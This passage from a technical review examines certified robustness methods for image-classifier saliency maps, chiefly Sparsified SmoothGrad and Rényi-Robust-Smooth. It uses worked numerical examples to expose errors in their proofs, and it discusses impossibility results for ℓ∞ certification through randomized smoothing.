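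A relaxed variant supports this explanation. Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the top fraction γ of gradients to 1 and those outside the top fraction τ to 0, then divides the rest by the gradient at the γ cut-off. With γ = 0, the small gradients still become zeros, but the largest gradient again sets the scale, and almost nothing could be certified. With γ = 0.01, the certificates were only slightly worse than those of the fully sparsified method, so capping the top 1% of gradients was enough to make them useful. In the example, if the gradient at that cut-off were 5, the highlighted pixel would score 0.4 and the background pixel 0.1. That gap is wide enough to certify at ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2.

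Because every copy has the same number of ones, Levine and colleagues can also recommend a value for τ. A pixel that is set to one in at least half of the copies has a score of at least 0.5. According to the table, it stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.32 or less. The scores of all pixels add up to τn, so fewer than τn/0.32, or about 3.1τn, pixels can score more than 0.32. The pixel therefore remains in the top 3.1τn under any allowed attack. With unlimited copies and a very small ρ, the factor falls to 2, which is why Levine and colleagues suggest setting τ to half of k/n. For the top fifth of an image, this gives τ = 0.1. With the noise and sampling error in the table, the same guarantee would require a τ of about 0.064.

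Increasing the noise level σ can strengthen or weaken the certificate, because it reduces ρ/σ but also makes the noisy maps agree less. If the noise completely obscured the image and made the rankings random, every pixel would score τ, leaving no gap to certify.

### What the ImageNet certificates cover

Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet photographs with a pretrained ResNet-50. They set ρ to 0.03 and reported the overlap guaranteed for 60% of the images. Sparsified SmoothGrad had substantial certificates, unlike the scaled version. When k is a fifth of the total, two unrelated maps would share 20% of their top k values by chance, so only a guarantee above 20% shows that part of the ranking survives.

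The allowed change is very small. In an image stored with 256 brightness levels, a change of ℓ2 size 0.03 can alter 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one level each, or a single value by seven levels. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which may change every value by 8 levels, can reach an ℓ2 size about 400 times as large. Even the smallest radius that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet labels, 0.5, is 17 times the 0.03 used for the maps.

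### Attacks on the maps

To test larger changes, Levine and colleagues adapted the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to the ℓ2 norm. Their version uses the derivative itself instead of only its sign, starts from several random points, and shortens any step that would change the label. Votes of 0 and 1 have no useful derivative, so they used the relaxed variant in the tests, with γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1.

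On 144 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the relaxed variant kept significantly more of its top quarter of values than SmoothGrad did. Quadratic SmoothGrad did about as well as the relaxed variant, although its ImageNet certificates were practically zero, so a near-zero certificate is not evidence that a map is fragile. The relaxed variant's certificate was also well below the measured overlap for the large changes in this test.

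The measured overlap probably overstates robustness. The attacker searched for changes on a separately trained network with smooth curves in place of ReLUs, and a search on the defended network might do more damage. The attacker also used only 512 copies when attacking maps averaged over 8,192.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether training a network to resist misclassification attacks makes its maps robust. They trained a small network on MNIST digits altered to cause misclassification, then attacked its plain gradient maps. The top quarter of pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 58.5% on average, against 57.3% for a network with ordinary training. The attack on maps leaves the label unchanged, so making the label stable does little to stop it. The maps from the attack-trained network looked clean, so a map's appearance is a poor guide to its robustness.

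Levine and colleagues got much better results by adding a training penalty on the squared distance between the maps of clean and attacked images. The overlap under the same attack rose above 80%, and classification accuracy fell only slightly even with a very heavy penalty. However, this result has no certificate.

### Tied scores

An average of T votes of 0 or 1 can take only T + 1 values. With 50 copies, each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph gets one of 51 possible scores, and many of the top pixels tie. Levine and colleagues consider ties very unlikely in practice, which is plausible for the smoothed map but not for a map estimated from samples.

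Liu and colleagues tested the method on VOC2007, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They measured how often the top-ranked pixels fell inside the right box. When they broke ties at random, the results for fewer than ten pixels were so poor that they left those results off their chart. They also tested a version that orders tied pixels by the sum of their raw noisy maps, which restores some of the information that is lost in the voting.

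Using few copies also makes the maps less robust. When Liu and colleagues attacked the maps with changes of up to 8/256 per value, the overlap was 57.0% with 30 copies but only 22.1% with five. Five copies allow only six different scores, so many pixels tie. Ties are much rarer in their own method because each vote depends on the pixel's full rank.

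## Voting by rank with a Rényi guarantee

Liu and colleagues' method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, replaces the ones and zeros of Sparsified SmoothGrad with graded votes that depend on each pixel's exact rank. They released a preprint in 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2022.

### From ranks to votes

The defender chooses a way of computing the base map, such as the plain gradient, and a fixed list of votes v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ vₙ that add up to 1. The method has four steps:

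1. Make T copies of the image and add independent random noise to each.
2. Compute a saliency map for each copy.
3. Rank the pixels in each map and give the pixel in j-th place the vote vⱼ.
4. Average each pixel's votes over the T copies.

The votes in each copy add up to 1, so the averaged scores do too, and each score is the pixel's share of the total vote. *Certifiably robust interpretation* (2023), a patent on the method, claims values of T from about 20 to about 200, with the choice depending on the user's computing resources.

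Liu and colleagues take the votes from a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

vⱼ = (1/Z) × 1/(1 + e^(η(j − k*))).

Z is the constant that makes the votes add up to 1. The parameter k* sets the rank at which the curve has fallen to half its maximum, and η sets how steeply it falls. As η grows, the curve turns into a step, so the first k* places share the vote equally and the others get nothing. These are the binary votes of Sparsified SmoothGrad, divided by the number of ones. Binary voting is therefore a special case of voting by rank, and the Rényi proof also applies to it.

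In their tests, Liu and colleagues set η to 0.0001, which makes the curve very gradual. On a map of 224×224 pixels with a k* of 2,500, for example, the pixel in first place gets only 12% more votes than the one in 2,500th place, and the pixel in 12,500th place still gets 54% as many as the one in 2,500th. The first 2,500 places share about 16% of the total vote, whereas with a step they would share all of it. A pixel that slips from 2,500th to 2,501st place loses 0.005% of its vote on this curve, but would lose all of it with a step.

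The proof works for any fixed list of non-negative votes that add up to 1. The shape of the curve affects the certificate only through the shares it produces.

### Four ways to combine the same maps

Suppose five noisy copies of a four-pixel image produce the gradients below. In each copy, the binary votes go to the top two pixels, and the graded votes are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from highest rank to lowest. A sigmoid with k* = 2.5 and η = 0.85 gives almost exactly these graded votes.

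| Pixel | Gradients in five copies | Mean | Median | Binary votes | Graded votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| X | 6, 6, 6, 3, 3 | 4.8 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Y | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Z | 90, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 18.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Pixel Z has the highest mean because of one huge gradient, and it comes last under the other three rules. Both kinds of vote cap the influence of any single copy. The median is also unaffected by the outlier, but it puts X ahead of W because X has the higher gradient in three of the five copies, no matter how far X falls behind in the other two. Graded votes put W and X closer together than binary votes do, because X comes first in two copies and binary votes do not distinguish first place from second.

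*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA, a method based on the median. It works with any saliency method and starts from N noisy copies of the image, ten by default. A pixel's score in a random copy is above its median half the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. The number of copies with a score above the median therefore behaves like the number of heads in N fair coin tosses. Ten tosses produce at most one head or at least nine only 2.1% of the time, so the true median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest of ten scores with 98% confidence.

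MeTFA averages only the scores near the median. At the default settings, these are the second-lowest to the eighth-lowest of the ten. As N grows, the averaged range narrows and the result approaches the median. Gan and colleagues prove that MeTFA's variance falls at least as fast as 1/N, which they describe as the same speed as SmoothGrad or faster. But this compares only the rates. If a pixel's scores follow a bell curve, the median of a large sample has a variance 57% higher than the mean's.

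These theorems cover the error from using a limited number of copies, but they do not bound the effect of an attacker moving the centre of the noise. The exact Gaussian rule from the previous section could fill this gap. Applying it to the event "the score exceeds t" for every t shows that, after a change of ℓ2 size ρ, the new median lies between the Φ(−ρ/σ) and Φ(ρ/σ) quantiles of the old scores. For ρ = 0.25σ, these are the 40th and 60th percentiles. The median could therefore have a certificate even for raw gradients, which have no upper limit.

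### The smoothed map as a lottery

Imagine a lottery that draws one pixel. Someone adds random noise to the image once, computes the map and ranks the pixels. They then draw a rank at random, with probability vⱼ for rank j, and announce only the pixel at that rank. The probability that they announce pixel *i* is

mᵢ = v₁ × Pr[pixel *i* ranks first] + … + vₙ × Pr[pixel *i* ranks last].

The probability that the lottery picks a pixel is also the pixel's expected vote, so the smoothed map lists the lottery's probabilities. The votes must therefore be non-negative and add up to 1. The rank must also be drawn independently of the clean image. For example, the proof would fail if the defender set k* by looking at the base map.

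As in the certificate for labels, an attack of ℓ2 size at most L shifts the distribution of noisy images by at most αL²/(2σ²), and the rest of the lottery is post-processing. If m and m′ are the smoothed maps before and after the attack, then

D_α(m′‖m) ≤ αL²/(2σ²).

The same bound holds with m and m′ exchanged, because the Gaussian formula is symmetric. The bound also covers any norm between ℓ1 and ℓ2, because a change is at least as large in such a norm as in ℓ2.

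The bound can be very loose, because a single announced pixel carries little information about the noisy image. For the attack on the toy network, the bound at order 2 is 0.02 nats. With graded votes of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack changes the smoothed map from (0.306, 0.294, 0.1, 0.3) to (0.294, 0.306, 0.1, 0.3), a divergence of only 0.0008 nats.

### A product that should be a sum

Liu and colleagues take a longer route to the same bound. They define a map as "Rényi robust" if a quantity resembling the Rényi divergence between m and m′ stays below ε. In the preprint, the definition multiplies terms over the pixels where a divergence adds them:

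1/(α − 1) × ln ∏ᵢ mᵢ^α / m′ᵢ^(α−1).

The product does not measure how far apart two maps are. At order 2, comparing the map (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) with itself gives −6.03 instead of zero. The result is the same if the attack reverses the map to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), because reordering the shares does not change their product. Replacing the product with a sum gives the Rényi divergence, which is zero for the unchanged map and 0.79 nats for the reversed one.

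The later proof about the top k pixels uses a sum, so the product is probably a slip. The step that is supposed to establish Rényi robustness needs repair, though. It applies Radon's inequality to a single pixel and never adds up the results over all pixels. The inequality itself is sound. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that pixel *i* has rank *j* before the attack, and p′ᵢⱼ the same probability afterwards. Then for each pixel,

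mᵢ^α / m′ᵢ^(α−1) ≤ Σⱼ vⱼ × pᵢⱼ^α / p′ᵢⱼ^(α−1).

The last step of the proof is to sum both sides over all pixels and group the terms by rank. For a fixed rank, the probabilities pᵢⱼ are the chances that each pixel holds that rank in a noisy copy. Finding which pixel holds the rank is also post-processing of the noisy image, so the sum for each rank is at most e^((α−1)ε), where ε is the divergence between the noisy images. The votes add up to 1, so the weighted average over the ranks has the same upper bound. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the bound from the lottery.

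The top-k proof also measures the divergence between m and m′ in the opposite direction from the definition. This is harmless with Gaussian noise, because the bound is the same in both directions.

### The least divergence that breaks the top k

A limit on the divergence becomes a certificate once the defender knows how much divergence an attacker needs to break the guarantee. Suppose the guarantee is that at least a share β of the top k pixels stays in the top k. To break it, the attacker must replace at least k₀ = ⌊(1 − β)k⌋ + 1 of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. For k = 4 and β = 3/4, k₀ is 2.

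Swapping pixels with similar shares takes the least divergence. The attacker therefore replaces the k₀ lowest-ranked pixels of the top k with the k₀ highest-ranked pixels outside it. These 2k₀ pixels form the set S. The attacker only needs to make their shares equal, since a tie may go against the defender.

What remains is to choose the new shares so that the divergence is as small as possible. Inside S, the 2k₀ pixels act like pixels that all started with the same share

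M = [average of mᵢ^(1−α) over S]^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average that leans towards the smaller shares. It is the harmonic mean at α = 2 and approaches the geometric mean as α falls to 1. Replacing every share in S with M leaves a total slightly below 1:

N = 2k₀M + (sum of the shares outside S).

Dividing all the shares by N brings the total back to 1, and this is the cheapest way to do so. The sum inside the divergence then comes to N^(1−α), and its logarithm divided by α − 1 is

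ε_robust = −ln N.

For k = 1, this is the formula that Li and colleagues derived for labels, with pixels in place of labels. The top k cannot lose k₀ pixels as long as αL²/(2σ²) is below ε_robust. Solving for L and choosing the best order gives the certified radius:

L = σ × (the largest value of √(2ε_robust/α) over all α > 1).

The preprint describes S correctly in words but misprints the index range in this formula as k − k₀ to k + k₀ + 1, which includes two pixels too many. For the shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) with k = 2 and no change allowed, code that uses the printed range would give a radius of at least 1.28σ instead of the correct 0.14σ.

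The derivation also has a gap when k₀ is 2 or more. Take the shares (0.7, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08) with k = 2, and suppose the attacker wants to replace both top pixels. The formula is based on all four pixels ending at 0.25, which requires a divergence of 0.440 nats as α approaches 1. But the second pixel only has to fall behind the last two, so the attacker doesn't need to raise it from 0.12 to 0.25. The shares (0.272, 0.184, 0.272, 0.272) also put the last two pixels level with the first and ahead of the second, and they require only 0.427 nats. The formula therefore overstates the divergence the attacker needs.

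The error comes from a claim Liu and colleagues borrow from Li and colleagues, that the smallest successful attack never reverses the order of two shares. That is true if only one label or pixel has to be overtaken, but not if two or more have to leave the top k. A defender can fix the formula by equalizing the shares of only the pixels that block the attack.

### Comparing the two radii

Liu and colleagues claim tighter bounds than earlier work for every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. The reason they give concerns ℓ∞, where converting the ℓ2 certificate of Levine and colleagues gives a loose bound. For ℓ2, both proofs can apply to the same map.

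Suppose the binary votes in the table of gradients are the exact probabilities of reaching the top two: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each copy has two votes, so the vote shares are half of these probabilities, or (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The defender wants to guarantee that W and X stay in the top two.

The Rényi proof has to rule out a tie between X and Y, which have shares of 0.3 and 0.2. As α approaches 1, M is √(0.3 × 0.2) = 0.2449, and N is 2 × 0.2449 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9899. A tie therefore requires a divergence of at least −ln 0.9899 = 0.0102 nats, which gives a radius of √(2 × 0.0102) × σ, or 0.14σ. Other values of α give practically the same result.

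The exact Gaussian rule uses the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which are 0.253 and −0.253 on the converted scale. An attack of size ρ can move each converted value by at most ρ/σ, so the probabilities of X and Y can become equal only when ρ reaches 0.25σ. As with labels, nobody can certify against a larger attack from these probabilities alone.

With σ = 0.1, the noise level Liu and colleagues use, the two radii are 0.014 and 0.025. The first allows a single pixel value to change by three brightness steps, and the second by six.

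About half of the difference comes from replacing the exact rule with a Rényi divergence. The Rényi method certifies 0.20σ when applied directly to the question of whether X is in the top two. The rest of the difference comes from the lottery, which outputs only one of the two winning pixels and so halves the divergence.

Graded votes widen the difference between the two proofs:

| Votes | Shares of W, X, Y, Z | Rényi radius | Exact radius |
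|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |
| Graded | 0.32, 0.30, 0.22, 0.16 | 0.11σ | 0.34σ |

The exact rule requires scores between 0 and 1. The graded votes run from 0.1 to 0.4, so subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.3 turns the shares of X and Y into scores of 0.67 and 0.40. The Rényi radius depends only on the shares, not on the range of the votes. If the ranking were the same in every copy, the graded votes would also produce the shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). No attack could then change the smoothed map, but the Rényi radius would still be 0.14σ.

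A weaker guarantee, that at least one of the top two pixels stays there, allows larger changes. With binary votes, the Rényi proof certifies it up to 0.51σ. The exact rule certifies it up to 0.84σ, because the attacker would have to raise even Z to W's level. The published test of Levine and colleagues compares W with Y, which is one rank stricter than necessary, and certifies the guarantee up to 0.55σ.

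### How the number of votes affects the result

In a real image, the lottery picks only one of thousands of winning pixels. Suppose each copy has 15,000 binary votes, spread over three groups of 7,500 pixels. Each pixel in the first group always gets a vote, each in the second gets one 60% of the time, and each in the third gets one 40% of the time. For k = 15,000, the Rényi proof guarantees that the top k stays complete only for perturbations up to 0.0016σ, while the exact rule certifies 0.25σ. The Rényi bound is so small because swapping a single pair of pixels changes only a tiny part of the total vote.

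The Rényi radius rises substantially, to 0.14σ, when the guarantee is that more than half of the top k stays. The attacker then has to replace 7,500 pixels, and the divergences for all these swaps add up. In this example, the radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels the attacker must replace. The exact rule gives 0.25σ again, since it compares pixels in pairs and its result doesn't depend on how many pairs have to change.

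For the same reason, the Rényi proof can also give the stronger guarantee. Suppose each copy casts one vote, for its top-ranked pixel out of ten. Five of the pixels each rank first 18% of the time, and the other five 2% each. The defender wants to guarantee that at least one of the top five stays in the top five. The pairwise test compares 0.18 with 0.02 and certifies 0.57σ, while the Rényi proof certifies 1.03σ.

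The pairwise test treats each pixel as if its votes all came from the noisy copies that are easiest to attack. This can be true of one pixel but not of all five, because two pixels can never win the same copy. The Rényi proof accounts for this because the shares have to add up to 1. Whether the claim of tighter bounds holds for ℓ2 therefore depends on the votes and the guarantee.

The defender can use the same fact with the exact rule by applying the rule to the combined total for the five leading pixels. Together, these pixels win the vote 90% of the time. To replace all five, an attack would have to lower that total to 50% or less, which requires a size of at least 1.28σ.

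## Noise shape and changes spread over every pixel

Gaussian certificates cover changes of limited ℓ2 size, but attacks on saliency maps usually limit the ℓ∞ size instead. Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee makes it much weaker for large images. Liu and colleagues try to avoid the conversion by changing the shape of the noise, and they claim certificates for every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞.

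### Matching the noise to the attack

For any number p of at least 1, the ℓp size of a change δ is

(|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

When p = 2, the ℓp size is the usual ℓ2 size. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and the ℓp size approaches the ℓ∞ size.

Liu and colleagues draw their noise from the generalised normal distribution, whose density at x is proportional to

exp(−(|x|/s)^b).

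The shape b is 1 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, and 2 for the Gaussian. As b increases further, the distribution gets a flatter top and steeper sides, and it approaches a uniform distribution. The scale s is set so that the standard deviation is σ for every shape, which makes s 1.41σ for shape 2 and 1.72σ for shape 4.

The defender picks the shape from the largest p that the attacker might use:

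- If p = 1, use shape 1.
- If p is above 1, round it up to the next even number and use that as the shape.
- Never go above 2⌈(ln n)/2⌉, where n is the number of values in the image and the brackets mean rounding up.

A defender who knows nothing about the attack uses the highest allowed shape. The shape is capped because the ℓp norm for p = ln n is at most e (about 2.72) times the ℓ∞ norm, so the two are nearly interchangeable. For the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, ln n is 11.9 and the rule gives shape 12. Liu and colleagues use shape 10 in their tests and say only that they chose it with the image size in mind.

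The rule has some intuitive appeal. When every value gets independent Gaussian noise, all noise patterns of the same ℓ2 size have the same density. With noise of shape 4, the same is true of patterns with the same ℓ4 size, so it seems natural that this noise should protect against changes of limited ℓ4 size.

### The cost of shifting one value

For shapes above 2, the proof uses only the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1. In this limit, the divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. If an attacker shifts one value by Δ, and the noise has shape 4, the logarithm of the ratio is

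[(x − Δ)⁴ − x⁴]/s⁴ = [−4x³Δ + 6x²Δ² − 4xΔ³ + Δ⁴]/s⁴.

The noise is symmetric, so the terms with odd powers of x average to zero. The average of x² is σ², and s⁴ is 8.75σ⁴. The divergence is therefore

0.685(Δ/σ)² + 0.114(Δ/σ)⁴.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version of this formula as Lemma 4 of their preprint. The preprint prints the binomial coefficients upside down, which matters to anyone repeating the calculation for other shapes. The lemma is otherwise correct, but it describes only a single value.

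The theorem that follows applies the lemma to a whole image. It inserts the ℓp size of the entire change in place of Δ, as if the attacker had put all of it into one value. For Gaussian noise this is harmless, because the squared shifts add up to the squared ℓ2 size however the attacker distributes them. For shape 4 it is wrong. The noise at each value is independent, so the divergences add, and the total is

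0.685(ℓ2 size/σ)² + 0.114(ℓ4 size/σ)⁴.

A limit on the ℓ4 size controls only the second term. The first term still depends on the ℓ2 size, which can be far larger.

If an attacker puts a change of ℓ4 size exactly σ into one value, the divergence is 0.685 + 0.114 = 0.80 nats, which matches the theorem's limit. If the attacker spreads a change of the same size evenly over 150,528 values, each value shifts by σ divided by the fourth root of 150,528, or σ/19.7. The first term becomes 150,528 × 0.685/19.7² and the second is still 0.114, so the total is about 266 nats, more than 300 times the limit. At σ = 0.1, this attack changes each value by only 1.3 brightness steps.

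### The same sum for ℓ∞

The standard attack in the tests by Liu and colleagues has an ℓ∞ size of 8/256, so with σ = 0.1 it shifts each value by up to 0.3125σ. For Gaussian noise, the total Rényi divergence was 14,700 nats at α = 2, and it falls to half that as α approaches 1. The table compares this limit for several noise shapes.

| Noise shape | One value shifted by 8/256 | All 150,528 values shifted by 8/256 |
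|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace) | 0.085 nats | 12,800 nats |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.049 nats | 7,350 nats |
| 4 | 0.068 nats | 10,200 nats |
| 10 | 0.183 nats | 27,600 nats |
| 12 | 0.240 nats | 36,200 nats |

For shape 12, the theorem multiplies the ℓ∞ size by e and applies the one-value formula once, which gives a limit of 5.8 nats. The true divergence can be over 6,000 times larger.

Flatter noise also increases the divergence. For small shifts, the divergence is proportional to Δ², with a coefficient of 0.5/σ² for Gaussian noise, 0.69/σ² for shape 4 and 1.91/σ² for shape 12. The Cramér–Rao inequality implies that the Gaussian has the smallest coefficient among all smooth noise distributions with the same standard deviation. The remaining terms in the formulas for the even shapes above 2 are all positive, so Gaussian noise gives a lower divergence than any of those shapes for every possible change,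 including a change to a single value.

A map is certified only if the divergence stays below ε_robust, the least divergence that breaks the guarantee about the top k pixels. ε_robust cannot exceed −ln m, where m is the smallest of the vote shares that the attacker has to make equal. With the graded votes described earlier, a map of 224×224 pixels and a k* of 2,500, even the last-placed pixel gets about a millionth of the total vote in every copy. No map made with these votes can therefore have an ε_robust above 14 nats, let alone thousands.

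### A map that breaks the certificate

A proof can have a gap and still have a true conclusion. Here, however, a network with two linear pieces shows that the theorem itself is false. Let A be the sum of all the values in the top half of an image and B the sum of those in the bottom half, and let the class score be

S = max(−A, B − nt).

The second branch is larger when A + B exceeds nt, which means the image's mean brightness exceeds t. If the mean is below t, the derivatives are −1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half, so the map highlights the top half. If the mean is above t, the derivatives are 0 in the top half and 1 in the bottom half, so the map highlights the bottom half. The label never changes if every other class has a constant, much lower score.

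Suppose the mean brightness of a mid-grey image is half a brightness step, or 1/512, below t. The defender adds noise of shape 12 with σ = 0.1. The noise nearly cancels out when averaged over 150,528 values, so the mean brightness of a noisy copy has a standard deviation of only 0.1/388 = 0.00026. The threshold t is 7.6 standard deviations away. Only about 2 copies in 100 trillion have a mean brightness above t, so the smoothed map highlights only the top half of the image.

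An attacker now brightens every value by one step, an ℓ∞ change of 1/256, or 0.0039. This puts the mean brightness 7.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The smoothed map then highlights the bottom half, and its top 75,264 values have no overlap with those from before the attack.

With binary votes for the top half of each ranking, ε_robust is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the guarantee that at least half of the top values stay in the top half. According to Liu and colleagues' ℓ∞ formula, this guarantee holds for changes of up to 0.017, or about 4.4 brightness steps. But a change of one step was enough to replace every highlighted value. The correct divergence for that step is about 440 nats, so the guarantee would not follow from a proof that adds up the divergences.

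The abstract of the 2022 journal version of *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* still claims provable robustness for every norm, including ℓ∞. Such a claim can be true in a weak sense, because any ℓ2 certificate becomes an ℓ∞ certificate when its radius is divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the image. This works because a change of at most L per value has an ℓ2 size of at most L√n. But for a 224×224 colour image, it divides the radius by about 388. Liu and colleagues criticise the certificate of Levine and colleagues for this loss, and their own plotted theoretical ℓ∞ bounds depend on avoiding it.

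Even the highest possible ε_robust for the graded votes, 14 nats, would then certify an ℓ∞ change of only 0.0014 at σ = 0.1, a third of a brightness step. The Rényi radius in the four-pixel example with binary votes was 0.14σ, which on a full-size image would allow each value to change by about a hundredth of a step.

### Could a better noise distribution avoid the loss?

Three papers from February 2020 show that for ℓ∞ no noise distribution can do much better than the Gaussian. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions might give natural guarantees for other norms. The July 2021 preprint by Liu and colleagues cites none of the three papers.

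Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed over the n values, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ. They ask how large a radius anyone can certify from the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two most likely labels. If p₁ is at least one half, the ℓp radius cannot exceed

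σ/(2√2 × n^(1/2 − 1/p)) × [1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂].

For p = 2, the power of n disappears. For p above 2, the limit shrinks as the image grows, and for ℓ∞ it is proportional to 1/√n.

The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values, much like the one in the brightness example. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√n, while an attacker who shifts every value by ε moves the sum by εn, so the attacker's effect grows faster with n than the noise does. Kumar and colleagues place the boundaries between labels so that the classifier has the required p₁ and p₂, then calculate the shift at which the two labels become equally likely. They derive the formula above from this result using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean.

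Suppose the top label has a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%. For a 224×224 colour image and σ = 0.1, the limit on the ℓ∞ radius is 0.0018, or just under half a brightness step. Gaussian noise certifies 0.0006, so a different shape could at most triple the radius. To certify the attack size of 8/256 at these probabilities, independent noise of any shape would need a standard deviation of at least 1.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and Gaussian noise would need 5.2.

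Their second theorem covers the generalised normal distribution with any shape of at least 1, the same family that Liu and colleagues use. It limits the ℓp radius to

2σ/n^(1/2 − 1/p) × [√(ln(1/(1 − p₁))) + √(ln(1/p₂))],

as long as neither 1 − p₁ nor p₂ is astronomically small. This limit is the tighter of the two when p₁ is very close to 1. There, Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of it. The dependence on n is the same for shape 2 and shape 12.

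Uniform noise, the flat extreme of the family, is much worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that its ℓ∞ radius stays below 2√3σ/n whatever the probabilities, so it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For the same image at σ = 0.1, this limit is 0.0000023. The proof compares the cube of possible noisy images before and after the attack. When every value shifts slightly, the two cubes overlap very little, because a noisy image lies in both only if each of its n values falls within both cubes' ranges.

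In tests on CIFAR-10, noise of different shapes but the same σ made almost no difference to how often the classifier labeled noisy images correctly. A defender therefore cannot expect to compensate for a smaller radius by choosing a shape that gives higher accuracy on noisy images.

### Noise that is not independent

A defender could also use noise that is correlated between pixels or stronger in some of them. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows any noise distribution. It requires that, for every classifier, no ℓp change of size ε alters the smoothed label when the top two labels' probabilities differ by more than δ.

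The first step of the argument concerns only the noise. Such a guarantee can hold for every classifier only if the noise distribution and its shifted copy give every event probabilities that differ by at most a small δ. Otherwise, some classifier could detect the shift and change its label.

Suppose an attacker can move the image a fixed distance in some direction. If we divide the line in that direction into intervals of that length, the move shifts each interval onto the next. Blum and colleagues show that the probabilities of the noise landing in any two intervals differ by at most δ. Because there are infinitely many intervals, some must have a probability close to zero, so none can have a probability much above δ. The noise must therefore spread over at least about 1/δ intervals.

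For ℓ2 attacks, the intervals have length ε in every direction. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can also move along the diagonals of a cube, where the distance is ε√n if every value changes. At least n/2 such diagonals, each over half or more of the values, are at right angles to one another. The noise has to spread far along all of them, and Pythagoras' theorem adds up the squared lengths. For ℓ∞, the average variance per value must be at least

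ε²n/800 × (1 − δ)/δ².

For ε = 8/256, n = 150,528 and δ = 0.5, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.61, more than half the full brightness range. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant of 800, so the real requirement may be much higher. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 18 for the same guarantee. Blum and colleagues also show that the defender cannot confine the extra noise to a few unimportant pixels, because at least 99% of the values need a variance that grows in proportion to n.

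Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an ℓ2 radius by √n is almost the best possible way to get an ℓ∞ certificate from smoothing. They use this method on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. Changing each value by 2/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.435, and their certificates for it were competitive with other methods. The same change to a 224×224 colour image has an ℓ2 size of 3.04.

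The limits so far depend on the amount of noise. A defender could in principle add more, but no network can recognise much in an image when the noise is several times the brightness range. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, state the limit in terms of accuracy instead. If a certificate uses only how often each label comes up under noise, it cannot achieve non-trivial certified accuracy for ℓp changes above a constant times the smaller of 1 and n^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞ that is a constant times 1/√n, where 1/√n is about 0.0026 for a 224×224 colour image.

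### From labels to maps

These theorems are about classifiers, but they also limit map certificates, because a map can encode a label. For any classifier with two labels, "cat" and "dog", we can define a base map that highlights the left half of the image for "cat" and the right half for "dog". Each noisy copy votes 1 for every pixel in the highlighted half and 0 for the rest. In the smoothed map, the score of each left pixel is then the probability of "cat", and the score of each right pixel is the probability of "dog". The left pixels fill the top half of the ranking exactly when "cat" is the more likely label.

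Any two-label classifier can be turned into a base map that highlights one half of the image for one label and the other half for the other. If an attacker changes the winning label, the top-k overlap falls from 1 to 0. A method that guaranteed even a small overlap for every base map would therefore certify the label of every two-label classifier at the same noise and radius. For ℓ∞ on large images, the theorems rule out such a guarantee beyond a tiny radius. Graded votes don't help, because the half highlighted in more of the noisy copies still gets the larger share.

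The reduction relies on the main advantage of smoothing, which is that the proof holds for any network and any base map. These theorems would not apply to a certificate that used more information about the network, such as a limit on how fast its gradients can change. They are also little help in predicting how a particular network behaves under attack. Few useful classifiers depend only on mean brightness, and a map may well withstand ℓ∞ attacks that no smoothing certificate can rule out.

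### Certificates that survive

The Gaussian certificate for ℓ2 is unaffected and still covers every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ2, provided the defender corrects the formula for ε_robust when two or more pixels must leave the top k.

The separate ℓ1 certificate with Laplace noise is sound in principle as well. Its divergence curve bends upwards, so for a given ℓ1 size the attacker does best by putting the whole change into one value, and the one-value formula covers the worst case. The preprint misprints this formula, however. For noise with standard deviation σ, it should read

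1/(α − 1) × ln[α/(2α − 1) × e^((α − 1)√2L/σ) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) × e^(−α√2L/σ)].

Liu and colleagues write α − 1 instead of the first 2α − 1, and they divide by √2 where they should multiply. The printed formula gives a divergence above zero even if the attacker changes nothing.

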